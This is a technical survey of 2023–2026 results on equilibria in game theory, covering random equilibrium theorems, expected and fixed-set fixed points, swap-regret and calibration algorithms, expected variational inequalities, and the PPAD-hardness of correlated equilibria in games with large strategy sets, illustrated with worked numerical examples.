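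If the drivers cannot see the road and ice has probability 1/2, the average collision payoff is −2 and each driver goes with probability 1/3. A driver who learns that the road is icy would want to wait, because the expected payoff from going is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. When both can see the road, an equilibrium has to hold in each state separately, since a driver who could gain by acting differently on ice could change their behaviour on ice alone.

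With two states, we can find the equilibria one state at a time. But if the collision payoff is −c, where c can be any positive number, there are infinitely many states. We then have to choose an equilibrium for each c so that the strategies are random variables. The formula 1/(1 + c) does this here, but in general we need a theorem to show that such a choice exists.

Guo and his four colleagues proved an equilibrium theorem in their 2025 paper. *The random Kakutani fixed point theorem in random normed modules* (2025) describes it as a *dynamic* Nash equilibrium theorem and extends the theory to functions whose values are sets, such as sets of best replies. In the same year Tu and colleagues announced a random version of the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz principle, a more general equilibrium theorem and an algorithm for approximating the equilibrium.

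The first two appeared in the November 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues. The classical principle assigns a closed set to each corner of a simplex. If the sets assigned to the corners of each face, including the whole simplex, together cover that face, then all the sets have a point in common. In the random version, which set covers a given point may depend on the state. The equilibrium theorem that follows from it allows payoffs that are only *quasiconcave* in a player's own strategy, meaning that the strategies earning at least a given amount form a convex set. The 2025 paper had left this case open.

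Guo and colleagues also derive the random Brouwer theorem from their equilibrium theorem, using a two-player game. The first player chooses x to minimise the distance between x and y, and the second chooses y to minimise the distance between y and f(x). Each player can make their distance zero whatever the other chooses, so in equilibrium x = y and y = f(x), and x is a fixed point of f.

There is no algorithm yet. Tu and colleagues thought the nesting of their triangles would make one possible, but the algorithm will need a different basis.

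## 2023 to 2025: fixed points that hold only on average

A learner who may play a probability distribution instead of a single point needs only an expected fixed point of each rule. Expected fixed points are easy to find for any function, even a discontinuous one. Variational inequalities also become easy to solve when the solution can be a distribution instead of a point.

### Averaging along a path

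Let f be any function from a bounded set C to itself. Start at any point x₁, apply f to get x₂, apply it again to get x₃, and so on, then pick one of the first n points at random. The average displacement is

[(x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)] / n = (xₙ₊₁ − x₁) / n.

Suppose f maps a bounded set C to itself and is applied n times, starting from any point in C. The n displacements add up to the last point minus the first, because the points in between cancel, so the average displacement is at most the diameter of C divided by n. This argument does not require f to be continuous or C to be convex. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues used it to replace the fixed points in learning algorithms with points that are fixed only on average.

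The jumping function is 1 below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upwards, so a path starting at 0.3 goes to 1, then 0, then 1, and so on. The first ten points average 0.53 and their images average 0.5. The difference of 0.03 is below the bound of 0.1.

Repeated quarter turns of a disc of radius 1 take a point on the rim through the four corners of a square and back to its start, so the average displacement over the four points is exactly zero. Yet each corner moves by about 1.41 in a single turn, and the only fixed point, the centre, is at distance 1 from all of them. If each turn is one radian instead, the path never returns to its start, but the average displacement over 100 points is at most 0.02. The method also works on a ring, where a half turn has no fixed point. Two opposite points swap places, so their average displacement is zero, although their average position lies in the hole.

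If a function maps a compact, finite-dimensional set C to itself, some mixture of points in C has an average displacement of exactly zero. If there were no such mixture, there would be a direction in which no displacement points backwards and at least one points forwards. The function cannot move the points of C furthest in this direction any further forwards, and it does not move them backwards, so it maps the set of these points to itself. This smaller set is compact and has a lower dimension, so we can repeat the argument until only one point is left. That point is fixed, so putting all the weight on it gives zero displacement, which is a contradiction. The result can fail if C is not closed. For example, the function x/2 moves every point of (0, 1] down, so no mixture has zero displacement, although averages along paths still get as close to zero as we like.

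The path takes about 1/ε steps to reach an average displacement of ε, which is too many if we want 30 digits of accuracy. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the dimension and the number of digits. It adapts the "ellipsoid against hope", Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden's 2008 method for computing correlated equilibria.

The algorithm searches for a direction in which f moves every point backwards. No such direction exists, because f cannot move the point of C that lies furthest back in a given direction any further back, so that point rules the direction out. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidates. At each step it finds the point that rules out the direction at the centre, and discards the half of the ellipsoid that this point rules out. After polynomially many steps the ellipsoid is too small to contain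 a solution. The points found so far then together rule out every direction, and solving a small optimisation problem gives the weights for mixing them. For the jumping function, the point 0 rules out "left to right" and the point 1 rules out "right to left", and mixing them equally gives the distribution of the traffic light.

### Regret without fixed points

In the method of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, a no-external-regret learner proposes a rule φₜ in each round, and the player plays a fixed point of it. Suppose the player instead draws xₜ from an ε-expected fixed point of φₜ, and the payoff is linear, uₜ·x, with the size of uₜ scaled so that an average displacement of ε changes the payoff by at most ε. Then for every rule φ,

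average of uₜ·(φ(xₜ) − xₜ) ≤ average of uₜ·(φ(xₜ) − φₜ(xₜ)) + ε.

An expected fixed point works as well as an exact one because replacing xₜ by φₜ(xₜ) changes the average payoff by at most ε. Over T rounds, the regret bound adds up to at most the learner's external regret plus εT.

The payoff must be linear here. Suppose instead that it is −(x − 1/2)², and φ sends every point to 1/2. The even mix of 0 and 1 is an expected fixed point of φ, since x and φ(x) both average 1/2. But the player gets −1/4 every time and would have got 0 by following φ.

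Averaging also helps when the rules are linear. In the earlier example, repeatedly applying Blum and Mansour's matrix alternates between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), is the fixed point. With N actions, averaging along a path takes about N²/ε steps, while solving the linear equations takes about N³. For 10,000 actions and ε = 0.05, that is 2 × 10⁹ steps compared with 10¹².

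Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in rules that are not linear. Suppose a player has N yes-or-no decisions, and a rule may look at k of the planned answers before changing an answer. Regret against these rules is external regret when k = 0 and swap regret when k = N. Their algorithm brings the average regret below ε in N^(O(k))/ε² rounds, which is polynomial in N for each fixed k. The 2025 algorithm works on any convex set for which we can test membership. If m numbers are enough to describe each rule, the number of rounds it needs is polynomial in m and 1/ε.

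Finding expected fixed points is also necessary for low Φ-regret. Hazan and Kale's 2007 argument still applies if we replace the displacement of a single point with the average displacement of the player's distribution. With payoffs chosen in the same way, an algorithm whose Φ-regret over T rounds is at most √T must play an ε-expected fixed point of any given φ in Φ within about 1/ε² rounds. For single points, the argument turned a learning algorithm into a solver for a hard problem, but finding an expected fixed point is easy.

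### The swap-regret algorithms of 2023

In 2023, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, published low-swap-regret algorithms that do not compute fixed points. These algorithms arrange no-external-regret learners in levels.

With three levels and 1,000 rounds, the top learner chooses an action every 100 rounds. Each choice starts a new middle learner, which chooses an action every ten rounds. Each of those choices starts a new bottom learner, which chooses an action every round. In each round the player picks one of the three levels at random and plays that level's current action.

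Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the current actions from top to bottom, and let φ be any rule that replaces actions. While the top learner keeps a₁, the rule would always replace it with the same action φ(a₁). The middle learner that runs during these 100 rounds has low external regret, so on average it does almost as well as φ(a₁). In the same way, the bottom learner does almost as well as φ(a₂). Apart from the learners' own regrets, the average gain from φ is therefore at most the average of

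⅓[u(a₂) − u(a₁)] + ⅓[u(a₃) − u(a₂)] + ⅓[u(φ(a₃)) − u(a₃)] = ⅓[u(φ(a₃)) − u(a₁)],

which is at most 1/3 if payoffs are between 0 and 1. With n levels the bound is 1/n.

The cancellation is the same as along a path. Zhang and colleagues point out that the player's distribution is an approximate expected fixed point of the map that sends each level's action to the action of the level below. This map may not strictly be a function, since an action that appears at two levels may have two images, but the cancellation still holds.

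To bring the average swap regret below ε, we need about 1/ε levels, and each learner needs on the order of (log N)/ε² choices. Since every level multiplies the number of rounds, the total is about

((log N)/ε²)^(1/ε),

up to constant factors in the base and the exponent. It grows very slowly with the number of actions N, but exponentially with 1/ε.

The levels are useful when there are very many actions and the required accuracy is low. Consider a player with 100 yes-or-no decisions and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ actions. Ignoring constant factors, four levels with about 1,100 choices each are enough for an average swap regret of 0.5. That is 1.5 × 10¹² rounds, against about 3.5 × 10³² for Blum and Mansour's method. For a regret of 0.1, we need 20 levels with about 28,000 choices each, or 10⁸⁹ rounds, while Blum and Mansour's method needs only about 10³⁴.

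### Expected variational inequalities

A solution of the variational inequality for a function v on a compact convex set C is a point y with v(y)·(x − y) ≤ 0 for every x in C. Since these points are the Nash equilibria when v lists the payoffs of the players' actions, finding even approximate ones is PPAD-hard. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, look for a probability distribution over y for which

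average of v(y)·(x − y) ≤ ε for every x in C.

If v is bounded and measurable, approximate solutions exist for every ε > 0, even when v is discontinuous. The proof smooths v and applies Brouwer's theorem, as Foster and Hart do to get local distributions.

Foster and Hart's minimax theorem also has the same form as the inequality above. In *Calibeating* they describe a version of it as equivalent to von Neumann's. Zhang and colleagues present expected variational inequalities as a new relaxation of the classical problem. In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) identify expected variational inequalities with Foster and Hart's "outgoing minimax" problems and with the "accuracy certificates" that Arkadi Nemirovski and colleagues studied in 2010.

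The main novelty of 2025 was a faster algorithm. It avoids the exponentially large grid in Foster and Hart's linear program and runs in time polynomial in the dimension and the number of digits of accuracy.

If v(y) = f(y) − y, a solution need not be an expected fixed point of f, or the other way round. The even mix of 0 and 1 is an expected fixed point of the jumping function, but the average of v(y)(x − y) is 1/2 for every x. For the mix of 0.49 and 0.5, the average is only 0.0025.

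Farina and Perdomo describe a simple method for moderate accuracy. A no-regret learner chooses points y₁, y₂, …, and after each choice yₖ we announce the payoff function v(yₖ)·x. The learner's regret for not having always chosen x is the sum of v(yₖ)·(x − yₖ), so its average regret equals the error of the distribution that picks one of its choices at random. For example, let v be 1 below 1/2 and −1 from 1/2 upwards, and let the learner move by 0.1 in the direction of v each time. From 0.2 it goes to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.5. The even mix of these two points has an error of 0.05, while no single point has an error below 1/2.

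The faster algorithm also uses the "ellipsoid against hope" method. It searches for a point x that gains at least ε against every y, and rules out each candidate x by taking y = x, which makes the gain 0.

Zhang and colleagues also allow the alternative to depend on y. For a set Φ of rules, the average of v(y)·(φ(y) − y) must be at most ε for every φ in Φ. If the rules are linear, the algorithm can refute each one with its fixed point. It may be hard to check whether a matrix maps C into itself, but a 2024 method by Daskalakis and colleagues avoids this check. For any matrix, it finds either a fixed point in C or a hyperplane that separates the matrix from all the permitted ones, and the search can continue in both cases.

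If all possible rules are allowed, the problem becomes PPAD-hard again. A rule can then send each y to its own best alternative, so any solution must include a point that nearly solves the ordinary inequality.

### Correlated equilibria as expected solutions

Each kind of rule gives a different equilibrium when v lists the players' payoffs. If the rules are constant, the players' gains from switching to fixed strategies add up to at most ε. The distribution may not be a coarse correlated equilibrium, because one player's loss can offset another's gain in this sum. If each rule changes one player's strategy to a constant, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If each rule applies a linear map to one player's strategy, the solutions in finite games are the correlated equilibria.

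Linear rules that act on all the strategies together give a stricter test, since a player's new strategy may then depend on the others' strategies. Suppose a mediator at the crossing tells only the first driver to go, only the second driver to go, or both to wait, each with probability 1/3. This is a correlated equilibrium. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to go or to wait, so going gains nothing on average. But the rule "go if the other driver is told to wait" gains 1 whenever both are told to wait, or 1/3 on average. The traffic light passes the stricter test, because it only mixes two Nash equilibria and no rule gains anything at either. Every Nash equilibrium passes this test, and we can compute a solution that passes it, though not necessarily a Nash equilibrium, in polynomial time.

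In two-player zero-sum games, the average point of an expected solution is a Nash equilibrium. The two players' payoffs cancel in v(y)·y, and the remaining function is linear in y, so replacing the distribution by its average leaves the function's expected value unchanged.

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives another case where a single point can be computed efficiently. The Minty condition holds if some point x satisfies v(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0 for every y, so that v never points away from x. By the minimax theorem, this is true exactly when no distribution over y makes the average of v(y)·(x − y) negative for every x. If v does not change too fast, the algorithm finds either an approximate solution of the ordinary inequality or a distribution that makes all these averages negative, which proves that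 the Minty condition fails.

Expected variational inequalities are also used in forecasting. *Multicalibration* requires that the errors average out when weighted by any function h in some class, where h may depend on the forecast and on other information, such as the season. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) treats this like Φ-regret. A learner proposes a weight function hₜ, and the forecaster draws a forecast from a distribution that solves the expected inequality for v = hₜ. The expected weighted error is then at most ε whatever the outcome, and the learner's low regret extends this bound to every h in the class. Conversely, an efficient multicalibrated forecaster can be used to solve expected variational inequalities.

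### The price of giving up a single point

An expected fixed point of a continuous function gives an approximate fixed point if the points in its distribution are close enough together. How close depends on how fast the function varies.

Suppose f multiplies distances by at most L, the average displacement has length at most ε, and all the possible points lie within a distance r of one another. For any two of them, x and x′, the displacements f(x) − x and f(x′) − x′ differ by at most (L + 1)r, because the images differ by at most Lr and the points by at most r. If we average over x′, we find that

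distance from x to f(x) ≤ (L + 1)r + ε.

For the quarter turn of the disc, L = 1. If the corners of a square are at distance s from the centre, they are up to 2s apart, so the bound is 4s. Each corner actually moves by about 1.41s. The square on the rim is not very informative, but the corners of a square with s = 0.001 barely move.

Paths usually don't stay in a small region. In the thin-tube function that Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis used in 1989, a path may follow the tube through the cube. After 1,000 steps, the path's average displacement is at most a thousandth of the cube's diameter, although the path may still be far from the end of the tube and f may move every point on the path by the same distance.

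Foster and Hart's smoothing shows that every function on a compact convex set has a local expected fixed point, up to a small error. But if we could always find one quickly with r below ε/(L + 1), the bound would give us a point that f moves by at most 2ε. Finding such points is PPAD-hard, so for continuous functions, Brouwer fixed points are hard to compute because it is hard to keep the distribution local.

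*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to cycles. Let f_α move each point x a fraction α of the way to f(x). If the cube has diameter 1, consecutive points of a cycle of f_α are at most α apart, so a cycle of k points has r ≤ kα. The average displacement of f over the cycle is zero, so f moves each point of the cycle by at most (L + 1)kα. For small enough α, any method that finds short cycles of f_α therefore finds approximate fixed points of f.

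### Calibration from swap regret

Foster and Vohra's reasoning from calibrated forecasts to correlated equilibrium also works in reverse. Suppose a forecaster is scored each day by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. On the days with forecast p, the best single replacement for p is the frequency of rain on those days, and switching to it lowers the average score on those days by the squared difference between p and that frequency. The forecaster's swap regret is therefore the calibration part of the Brier score. In the earlier table of 20 days, replacing 20% by 40% and 75% by 50% lowers the score by 0.0325, which is the calibration part.

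The same holds for an event with d possible outcomes, where each forecast is a list of d probabilities. In 2025 Peng found a way to avoid the exponentially large grid of such lists, and *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, by Fishelson and three co-authors, explained it as a version of the 2023 swap-regret algorithms. In this version, the loss is −log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The best forecast for any set of days is again the average outcome, so each learner only has to announce the average of the outcomes it has seen.

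With three levels and 1,000 days, the forecaster on day 457 picks at random among the average outcomes of days 1 to 400, days 401 to 450, and days 451 to 456. If the first average is a poor forecast for days 401 to 500, the level below, which learns from those days, has a noticeably smaller loss. These improvements from level to level add up to at most about log d, so with enough levels most of them must be small. When the improvements are small, the forecasts are close to the average outcomes of the days on which the forecaster uses them.

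For an average error of ε this takes on the order of (log d)/ε² levels. With d = 100 outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is about 460 levels, and if each learner makes 100 choices, the method needs 10⁹²⁰ days. Fishelson and his co-authors also prove that if d is large enough, every forecaster needs a number of days exponential in a power of 1/ε. This follows because best replies to calibrated forecasts have low swap regret, so lower bounds for swap regret also apply to calibrated forecasting.

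In October 2026 Fishelson and Mohri, in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of days from about d^(1/ε²) to d^(O(1/ε)), using a method without levels. Each day the forecaster stores a weighted average of all past outcomes, with weight 1 for the latest, 1/3 for the one before, then 1/5, and so on. The forecaster then announces one of the stored averages at random, with probabilities proportional to the same weights. If it rained on the first day and stayed dry on the next two, the stored averages are 100%, 25% and 13%. On the fourth day the forecaster announces 13% with probability 0.65, 25% with probability 0.22 and 100% with probability 0.13.

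For 100 outcomes and an error of 0.1, the new bound is about 10²⁰ days if the constant in the exponent is 1. The method also handles d separate yes-or-no events at once, such as rain in each of d cities. All earlier methods for that problem needed a number of days exponential in d, even at a fixed accuracy.

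## 2026: fixed sets and the difficulty of correlated equilibrium

Linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium quickly when each player has few actions, but computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even then. In October 2026 Anagnostides and colleagues showed that this difference, which game theorists usually took to be general, can disappear when the players have large strategy sets. In that setting, finding an accurate correlated equilibrium that uses a limited number of strategy combinations is as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point. Their proof uses fixed sets, which are weaker than exact fixed points and stronger than expected fixed points.

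### Where the linear program works

The linear program has one variable for every combination of actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's "ellipsoid against hope" avoids this, but only if each player has a manageable number of pure strategies. A player with 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies. The same difficulty arises in poker, in choosing routes through a network, and in *concave games*, which J. B. Rosen introduced in 1965. In a concave game each player chooses a point from a compact convex set, and the average of two choices always pays at least the average of their payoffs. For such games the best general methods were the swap-regret algorithms of 2023, which are practical only at low accuracy.

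Proving that no fast method exists was also hard. A mixture of two correlated equilibria is another correlated equilibrium, so even if two equilibria each encode an answer to a hard problem, their mixture may encode neither answer. In May 2026, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues avoided this problem in *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* by starting from contractions, which have only one fixed point. They proved that computing correlated equilibria in concave games is at least as hard as finding that point. In the October result, the same six authors replaced contractions with arbitrary continuous functions, and they added this result to the May paper in November.

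### The imitation game

Let f be a continuous function from a cube to itself, with distances scaled so that the cube has diameter 1. Two players each choose a point of the cube, and their payoffs are

u₁(x, y) = −|x − y|² and u₂(x, y) = −|y − f(x)|².

The first player chooses x to match the second player's point y, and the second chooses y to match f(x). In a Nash equilibrium x = y and y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f.

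In a correlated equilibrium, a first player who receives the recommendation x knows only how y is distributed given x. The best reply is the average of y, so x must equal this average. Similarly, each y must be the average of f(x) over the recommendations x that can accompany it. So every point that the mediator recommends to the first player is a weighted average of values of f at such points.

A finite set with this property is a *fixed set*. There are three pictures to have in mind:

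- A single point that equals its own image is a fixed point.
- In a cycle, each point is the image of the one before, like the corners of a square under a quarter turn.
- In general, each point is an average of several images. Suppose f moves every point of the interval from 0 to 1 twice as far from 1/2, stopping at the ends. It sends 0.3 to 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.9. Since 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 and 0.7 = 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9, the points 0.3 and 0.7 form a fixed set, although f moves both by 0.2 and never brings either back.

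The weights define a random walk on the set. In the last example, the walk stays where it is with probability 0.75 and switches with probability 0.25, so in the long run it spends half its time at each point. The error of an approximate fixed set is the average distance, over a long walk, between each point and the corresponding average of images. If no player of the imitation game can gain more than ε by any rule, the first player's recommendations form a fixed set with error at most 2√ε.

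### Why concave payoffs require fixed sets

Every fixed set gives an expected fixed point, because if we draw each point x of the set with probability equal to its long-run frequency, x and f(x) have the same average. The converse is false. In the earlier example where the rule sends every point to 1/2, the even mix of 0 and 1 is an expected fixed point, but 0 and 1 do not form a fixed set because neither is an average of images.

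This difference matters when payoffs are curved. With the payoff −(x − 1/2)², that mix cost the learner 1/4 in every round. A fixed set rules out such losses. Let u be any concave payoff. Since x is a weighted average of images f(x′), u(x) is at least the weighted average of u(f(x′)). Averaging over the walk gives

average of u(x) ≥ average of u(f(x)),

so following f brings no gain. Conversely, if a distribution on finitely many points satisfies this inequality for every concave u, its points form a fixed set. A learner who must be safe from regret about f under every concave payoff therefore needs a fixed set, which is why fixed sets are also called convex expected fixed points.

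For a contraction, a fixed set contains only the fixed point. The point of the set furthest from the fixed point is an average of images, and every image is closer to the fixed point than that, unless the distance is zero. This made the proof of May 2026 possible, because the fixed point can then be recovered from any correlated equilibrium of the imitation game. For other functions, a fixed set may contain no point that f moves only slightly, as in the example of 0.3 and 0.7.

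### Slowing the function down

The previous section showed that f barely moves the points of a short cycle of f_α, the slowed-down function that moves each point a fraction α of the way to its image under f. For example, if f never increases distances and α = 0.00001, then f moves each point of a 100-point cycle by at most 0.002.

General fixed sets need not shrink in this way. In the example, f_α with α = 0.01 sends 0.3 to 0.298 and 0.7 to 0.702. The two points still form a fixed set, with weights of about 0.995 and 0.005. They form one at every speed, provided we can adjust the weights.

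Suppose the weights 0.995 and 0.005 also have to work at α = 0.001, possibly with two different points. The distance between those points must be 0.99 times the distance between their images. But at this speed f_α stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.001, so the two points must coincide, and that point is a fixed point of f.

Anagnostides and colleagues enforce this by combining several speeds in one function g, which takes a list of r points and moves each at a different speed. Each element of a fixed set of g is such a list, and a single set of weights has to work for all r speeds. If r is large enough, at least one point in one of the lists is an approximate fixed point of f.

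### Why several speeds are enough

In the random walk at one speed α, each step shifts the expected position by at most α on average, so a walk of far fewer than 1/α steps has an expected position close to its start. Because starting points and endpoints also have the same distribution over a long time, such a short walk seldom ends far from where it began.

A walk of M steps shifts the expected position in the direction opposite to the average displacement of f along the way, by Mα times that displacement. The shift cannot exceed the size of the cube, so the average displacement is at most 1/(Mα), which is small if M is much larger than 1/α.

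The endpoints of short walks are close together, and the displacements of f along long walks average nearly zero. An approximate fixed point requires both properties at once, and the example does not have both at α = 0.01. A walk of 10 steps ends at its starting point 95% of the time, but a walk of 1,000 steps is equally likely to end at 0.3 or 0.7.

The proof measures uncertainty about the endpoint by its *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to specify it. Entropy grows with the length of the walk but never exceeds log₂ k when there are k points. If the speeds are far enough apart, each can have a separate range of walk lengths, from much shorter than 1/α to much longer. The increases in entropy over these ranges add up to at most log₂ k, so with 1,000 points and 100 speeds, for example, the entropy rises by at most 0.1 bits over at least one range. At that speed, the endpoints of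 long walks are almost as close together as those of short walks. They form an approximate local expected fixed point, so f moves at least one of them only slightly.

The number of speeds grows only with the logarithm of the number of points, so g is not much larger than f, but the constants are enormous. For an f that never increases distances, a fixed set of up to 1,000 points, and a target point that f moves by at most 0.1, the formulas in the proof give 563,200 speeds, each about 66 million times slower than the last. The fixed set would have to be accurate to more than four million decimal places.

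Anagnostides and colleagues had already proved hardness for fixed sets with a constant number of points in low dimensions. They report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument with several speeds, which they then simplified.

### Number of points against accuracy

The theorem says that for every exponent C there is an exponent c such that, in d dimensions, finding a fixed set with at most d^C points and error at most d^(−c) is PPAD-hard. Through the imitation game, the same hardness result holds for finding correlated equilibria with at most d^C strategy combinations, even in two-player games where each player's payoff is quadratic in their own strategy. Since every mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, finding such a mixture is also hard.

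Another lower bound does not depend on PPAD. An algorithm that can access the game only by evaluating payoffs needs a number of evaluations exponential in d/log d, even if it can use randomness and fail a third of the time. The corresponding bound for fixed points is exponential in d, and the logarithm here comes from the extra speeds.

Fixed sets are easy to find at lower accuracy. If we apply f repeatedly from any starting point, the first n points form a fixed set with error at most 1/n, because the cancellation that gave expected fixed points works for every concave payoff. A thousand points give an error of at most 0.001, but the theorem concerns sets of that size with a far smaller error. It does not rule out methods whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε. If PPAD problems are hard, it does rule out methods whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, although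 such methods exist for expected fixed points.

The hardness extends to games in which each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy and the strategy sets are *polytopes*, sets defined by a list of linear inequalities. Since −|x − y|² = 2x·y − |x|² − |y|², only the term |x|² keeps the first player's payoff from being linear in x. Anagnostides and colleagues have this player also choose a number t, make the payoff fall as t rises, and add constraints that keep t above an approximation of |x|². For each coordinate of x, ten auxiliary variables define an approximation of its square with 1,024 straight pieces and an error below 0.0000003. A constant number of further players imitate x, so that products of its coordinates become products of different players' choices.

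For these games the proof needs exponentially fine accuracy. It starts from a circuit and must get every gate right, so the average error per gate has to shrink as the circuit grows. The number of speeds then grows polynomially instead of logarithmically, and the slowest becomes exponentially slow. If the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds, the proof still works when a constant fraction of gates fail, and accuracy of order 1/N^c is enough, where N is the length of the game's description. The November version still treats this part as conditional, despite OpenAI's proof.

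### Swap regret in large strategy sets

Players who keep their swap regret low reach a correlated equilibrium, so a fast enough learner would give an algorithm whose time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no such learner exists, a result that first appeared in a short earlier preprint. In some sequential decision problems with d possible endings, no learner can bring its expected average swap regret below ε within

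exp(c · min(d^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

rounds, for some constant c. This holds for linear payoffs, for opponents who ignore the learner's choices, and for learners with unlimited computing power.

The proof builds on an opponent that Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich designed for a learner with N separate actions. Only one action earns a reward in each round, and the learner's average swap regret stays above a constant divided by (log T)⁶ for any number of rounds T below N/4. To use this opponent, the proof must fit exponentially many actions into a small decision problem. In this problem, the learner picks one of k questionnaires, the opponent picks one of the n questions on it, and the learner answers yes or no.

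Each of the N actions becomes a random list of answers to one questionnaire. In each round one list is correct, and an action's payoff is the share of its answers that match the correct list minus the share that don't. The correct list scores 1. With 10,000 questions, an unrelated random list rarely scores more than 0.03, so a huge number of lists behave like separate actions. The learner cannot guess a list before that list has been correct for the first time.

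The bound grows slowly at first, since d^(1/14) is only 10 when d = 10¹⁴. It still grows faster than any polynomial in d, but it does not rule out algorithms that compute an equilibrium in some other way. Fishelson and his co-authors used it for their lower bound on high-dimensional calibration.

### Games played on a tree

The hard games above have strategy sets designed for the purpose. The most familiar games with many strategies are *extensive-form* games, such as poker, in which a tree of moves describes the game. It remains open whether some correlated equilibrium of such a game is always easy to find. Late in November, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, showed that the problem is at most as hard as finding Nash equilibria, for any number of players who never forget what they knew or did. They used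 GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive the results. The method has three steps:

1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium. An earlier theorem by Kousha Etessami places this step in PPAD.
2. Reduce the number of strategy combinations in it. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most 1 + N(N − 1) combinations are enough to preserve every player's gain from every deviation, where N is now the number of endings. For 100 endings that is 9,901.
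3. Use a linear program to adjust the probabilities of these combinations so that the largest gain is as small as possible. The smallest value is either 0 or above a known threshold. Step 1 is accurate enough to put it below the threshold, so it is 0.

The result is an exact correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, which an exact Nash equilibrium may not have.

Cheval and colleagues also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players when the equilibrium is limited to a prescribed number of strategy combinations, roughly the square of the size of the game. In their proof, a public coin toss decides whether the players play a hard game with r actions each or a version of matching pennies with m sides instead of two. In matching pennies, each player's side must look uniformly random to the other, which already takes m² combinations. If the limit is only slightly higher,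 there is almost no room for correlation in the hard game, so the players' actions there are nearly independent. With r = 10 and m = 1,024, matching pennies uses 1,048,576 of the 1,067,089 permitted combinations. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, the actions in the hard game then form a Nash equilibrium to within 0.094.

These games are hard only because of the limit on the number of combinations. If we allow about 100 times as many, we can find a correlated equilibrium of the 10-action game by linear programming and pair it with independent, uniformly random sides. Proving hardness without a limit will therefore take a different construction.

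A game with many pure strategies is not necessarily hard. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), the same six authors gave an efficient algorithm for games in which a fixed number of players move through a sequence of states for a limited number of rounds. Asking for a good equilibrium makes the problem harder. Cheval and colleagues had shown earlier that deciding whether an extensive-form game has a correlated equilibrium with total payoff above a given level is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

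### Equilibria with restricted deviations

A weaker equilibrium, in which players may depart from their recommendations only by rules from a set Φ, can be much easier to compute. The table shows what is known for a constant number of players. "Fast" means in time polynomial in the dimension and the number of digits of accuracy. The PPAD-hardness results assume a limit on the number of strategy combinations, as above.

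| Permitted rules | Payoffs linear in own strategy | Quadratic concave payoffs | Any concave payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Described by few numbers | Fast | Fast | As hard as contractions |
| All | PPAD-hard for polytopes, open for game trees | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

Linear rules are easy for every concave payoff because we can compute their exact fixed points. For each rule it considers from the middle row, such as a polynomial of low degree, the algorithm has to find a distribution over points under which the rule brings no gain for any permitted payoff. For linear payoffs, this distribution is an expected fixed point. For quadratic payoffs, the no-gain inequality has to hold only for quadratic functions. About d² numbers describe each of these functions, so Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang's method for contractions can find the distribution. The complete algorithm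 runs three nested ellipsoid searches.

With arbitrary concave payoffs, a single rule can make the problem hard. Let f be a contraction and let the payoffs be −‖x − y‖ and −‖y − f(x)‖, where ‖·‖ is the distance that f shrinks. Each player may either obey or replace the recommended point by its image under f. If we add up the two players' gains from following f, the terms containing the distance from y to f(x) cancel and leave

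‖x − y‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖.

In equilibrium the average of this is at most 0, but f shrinks distances, so x must always equal y. The second player could then get 0 by switching from y to f(y), so y must already be the fixed point. The payoff therefore determines which distance the solver has to handle. Quadratic payoffs are easy because they correspond to contractions in ordinary distance, which are easy.

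The problem in the middle row is easy for all concave payoffs if the running time may be polynomial in 1/ε. The algorithm replaces each expected fixed point with the first 1/ε points of a path, which form a fixed set with error ε.
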